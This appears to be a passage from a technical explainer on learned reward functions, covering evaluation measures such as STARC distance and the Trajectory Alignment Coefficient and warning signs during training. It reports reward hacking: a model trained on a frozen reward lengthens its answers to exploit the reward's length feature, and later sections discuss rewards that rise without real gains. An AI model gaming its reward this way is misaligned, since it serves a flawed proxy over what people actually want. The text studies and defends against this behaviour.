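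The researchers could find the cause because the reward has named features. For adults, the weight on length (in units of 2,048 tokens) was 2.57 and the weight on length squared was 2.75. Leaving aside the terms that multiply length by other features, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens makes the estimated odds that it is a demonstration more than ten times as high.

Refitting the reward during training, using the model's recent answers, prevented this. Length stayed near 648 tokens and the AUC near 0.54. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each version's answers to the original Qwen model's, excluding ties.

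| Training | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the frozen reward | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then the refitted reward | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then a frozen reward without the length feature | 83.7% |

Training on the frozen reward therefore undid much of what fine-tuning had achieved. Removing length from the features worked nearly as well as refitting, but the researchers had to know which feature to remove. When they skipped fine-tuning and trained the original model directly, a frozen reward with all eight features did not make the answers much longer, so a reward that passes the test with one starting model may fail it with another.

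Some of PARED's success also came from the features. Starting from the original Qwen model, maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores worked as well as PARED, at 72.4 per cent against 72.1. After fine-tuning, PARED did much better than maximising the average with Qwen, but worse with a Gemma model.

Refitting the reward is a good way to train a model, but it doesn't make the reward an accurate description of what the demonstrator wanted. The reward kept changing to correct whatever the model had begun to exploit, and by the end it barely separated the two sets of answers (AUC 0.54). The model's answers still differed from the demonstrations, and on a measure that compares all eight features at once, the difference grew during this training even as the judge rated the model more highly.

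Anyone who wants to reuse a learned reward eventually has to freeze it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) recommend freezing the reward, discarding the agent trained alongside it and training a new one from scratch. They tried this on rewards learned from simulated preferences between clips of a running robot. Giving the first agent more practice between rounds of comparisons improved its running, but new agents trained on the resulting reward ran worse. This is probably because the later comparisons were nearly all between clips of good running, so the reward gave poor guidance to untrained agents. Logs of skilled demonstrations also contain few examples of poor performance.

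In a simpler task, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms, and the training data contained little about the other room. A single neural network sometimes gave that other room a very high reward, and some new agents went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks reduced these false rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original.

### Comparing rewards when the true one is known

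In a simulation, the researcher wrote the true reward and can compare the inferred one with it directly. Subtracting one from the other can be very misleading, because two rewards can differ greatly in value and still lead to the same behaviour. On the two-page site, for example, the reward of 1 for reading leads to the same behaviour as the adjusted reward of 9 for opening, 0 for reading and −10 for going back.

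Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove such harmless differences before measuring anything. Skalse and Abate's scale of error for misspecified models is a measure of this type. One version has three steps:

1. Choose any policy π, compute its value function $V^\pi$ under the reward $R$, and replace the reward for each action with

$$c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

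2. Divide the result by its overall size, such as the square root of the sum of squares, so that doubling every reward makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

The first step removes potential shaping. It also averages over the outcomes an action can lead to, so it discards how the reward for following a link is split between the article and the error page.

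For the two-page site, the arithmetic is easiest with a policy that always scrolls on the list and goes back from the page. Under this policy and the adjusted reward, the list is worth 0 and the page −10. With γ = 0.9, the calculation recovers the original rewards, which are 9 − 0 − 9 = 0 for opening, 0 + 10 − 9 = 1 for reading, and −10 + 10 + 0 = 0 for going back.

| Reward function | Distance from the original by subtraction | STARC distance |
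|---|---|---|
| Adjusted: 9 for opening, −10 for going back | 13.5 | 0 |
| 2 for reading | 1 | 0 |
| 1 for opening, nothing for reading | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −1 for reading | 2 | 2 |

Subtraction makes the harmless adjustment look almost seven times as bad as reversing the person's preference.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance $d$ limits the damage that a wrong reward can do. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total reward of a policy. If the inferred reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ loses at most

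$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\, d$$

where $U$ is a constant for the task. They also prove the converse: when the distance is large, some switch that the inferred reward approves of loses a correspondingly large amount. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random tasks, the distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the true reward lost, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures. Estimates are rougher in continuous tasks. For a simulated robot arm, the method put five rewards in the expected order but gave a distance of 0.9 between two that were really equivalent.

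The distance between two rewards also depends on the setting. The two contradictory rewards from the earlier table are at distance 0 on the original site, but they lead to opposite behaviour once links open in background tabs. A researcher should therefore compute the distance with the transition probabilities of the setting where the assistant will be used.

### Locating errors in reasoning

In mathematics, the true reward for each step of an argument may be unknown, but the final answer can be checked. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to test a reward for individual steps. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to score the tokens of a worked solution. To stop the critic from merely recognising the expert's style, they labelled the model's own solutions as good examples when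 the final answer matched the expert's, and expert solutions with planted mistakes as bad ones.

The test used correct solutions to school mathematics problems, each with one number or operation changed in the middle. It measured how close the sharpest fall in the reward was to this mistake. In the best case, the fall was within seven tokens of the mistake 86.1 per cent of the time. That is only 30.1 percentage points above chance, because this version gave one score to each block of 15 tokens. The version that scored every token gives stronger evidence. With a Llama model, it located the mistake to within one token 65.8 per cent of the time, against about 12 per cent by chance. The critic was trained on planted mistakes, so natural ones may be harder for it to find.

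A reward that can locate errors is not necessarily fit for training. With a Qwen model, a reward that scored every token located the mistake to within one token 47.6 per cent of the time, about four times the chance rate. But the model trained on this reward solved only 38.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 70.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. The model trained on a reward that scored only the end of each solution solved 85.8 per cent.

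Fanconi and colleagues did not test open-ended tasks, which usually have no agreed mistake to plant. Earlier drafts could provide a rough substitute. If the poet who changed "Cold" to "Still" has kept her drafts, an observer can put "Cold" back and check whether the inferred reward falls.

### When nobody knows the true reward

The most direct substitute for a true reward is to ask the person to compare outcomes, as the judges in BASALT did with videos. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), turns such comparisons into a score for a reward function:

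$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, and $Q$ is the number they order oppositely. $X$ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ the pairs tied only in the person's judgement. If the person and the reward agree on eight pairs out of ten and disagree on two, the score is 0.6. Full agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1. The person doesn't need to rank everything.

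*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score is useful in practice. Eleven specialists adjusted the eight reward weights in a moon-landing game to match one expert's preferences. Six of them saw the score, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the five who did not. The difference is large, though the groups were tiny and results within them varied widely.

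The score covers only the pairs that the person has seen. If all of them come from ordinary behaviour, a high score gives little protection against the strange outcomes that optimisation can produce. The observer should therefore ask again after a trial period of training, with some of the trained system's outputs among the pairs. For a poem or an evening's browsing, the observer should also repeat a few pairs on another day, because if the person reverses a fifth of their own choices, no reward could match them perfectly.

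Planned changes to the setting are another substitute, and Villin and colleagues give a rule for choosing them. The observer first tries each available setting in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then always picks the setting that would add most to what the demonstrations so far have revealed. In simulated mazes, picking settings this way from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The chosen mazes often had walls blocking every goal. A noisy agent in such a maze wanders evenly, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

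The researchers also prove that the error in a new setting has two parts. More demonstrations reduce one part. The other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available settings can reveal, so more demonstrations in those settings will not reduce it. If every version of a shop's website sorts by price, for example, the shop may never learn what its customers would do without the sorting.

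An observer can also report the range of rewards that still fit the behaviour, instead of picking one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the action with the best worst case across that range. Suppose the person looking at kettles is either a buyer or someone collecting prices. A discount notice is worth 10 to the buyer and −5 to the price collector, and a table of prices is worth 4 to either. Under this rule the observer chooses the table, because its worst case is 4 and the notice's is −5. If the range includes absurd rewards, however, every action has a very bad worst case, and the rule isn't useful until someone excludes those rewards.

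### Signs that a reward should not be optimised

Some problems can be detected before any training. If two rewards fit the log equally well but lead to different actions, the log isn't enough to determine what the assistant should do. The same is true if the best action changes when the observer slightly alters an assumption, such as the discount factor.

The clearest warning during training is a reward that keeps rising while an independent measure does not. Fanconi and colleagues saw this in some runs on a broad test of scientific reasoning, where the learned reward rose without lasting gains in accuracy. They point out that when a critic can't distinguish the model's work from the expert's, this is a good sign only if accuracy is also rising. A poem has no accuracy to track, so the poet would have to rate new samples at intervals.

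An AUC well below 0.5 means the reward usually scores the system's work above the person's. This is a warning sign, and checking for it requires no ratings. The system might have surpassed the person, but if its outputs also differ greatly from the demonstrations in something countable, such as length, it has more likely exploited a flaw in the reward.

A reward that works at first can also fail if training continues for too long. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes repaired reward functions for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. All three still worked when used to train new policies from scratch. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training went on for much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends stopping after about the same number of steps as in the repair.

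A reward that shows these signs may still be useful for ranking a few options if a person makes the final choice, since they can ignore a poor suggestion.
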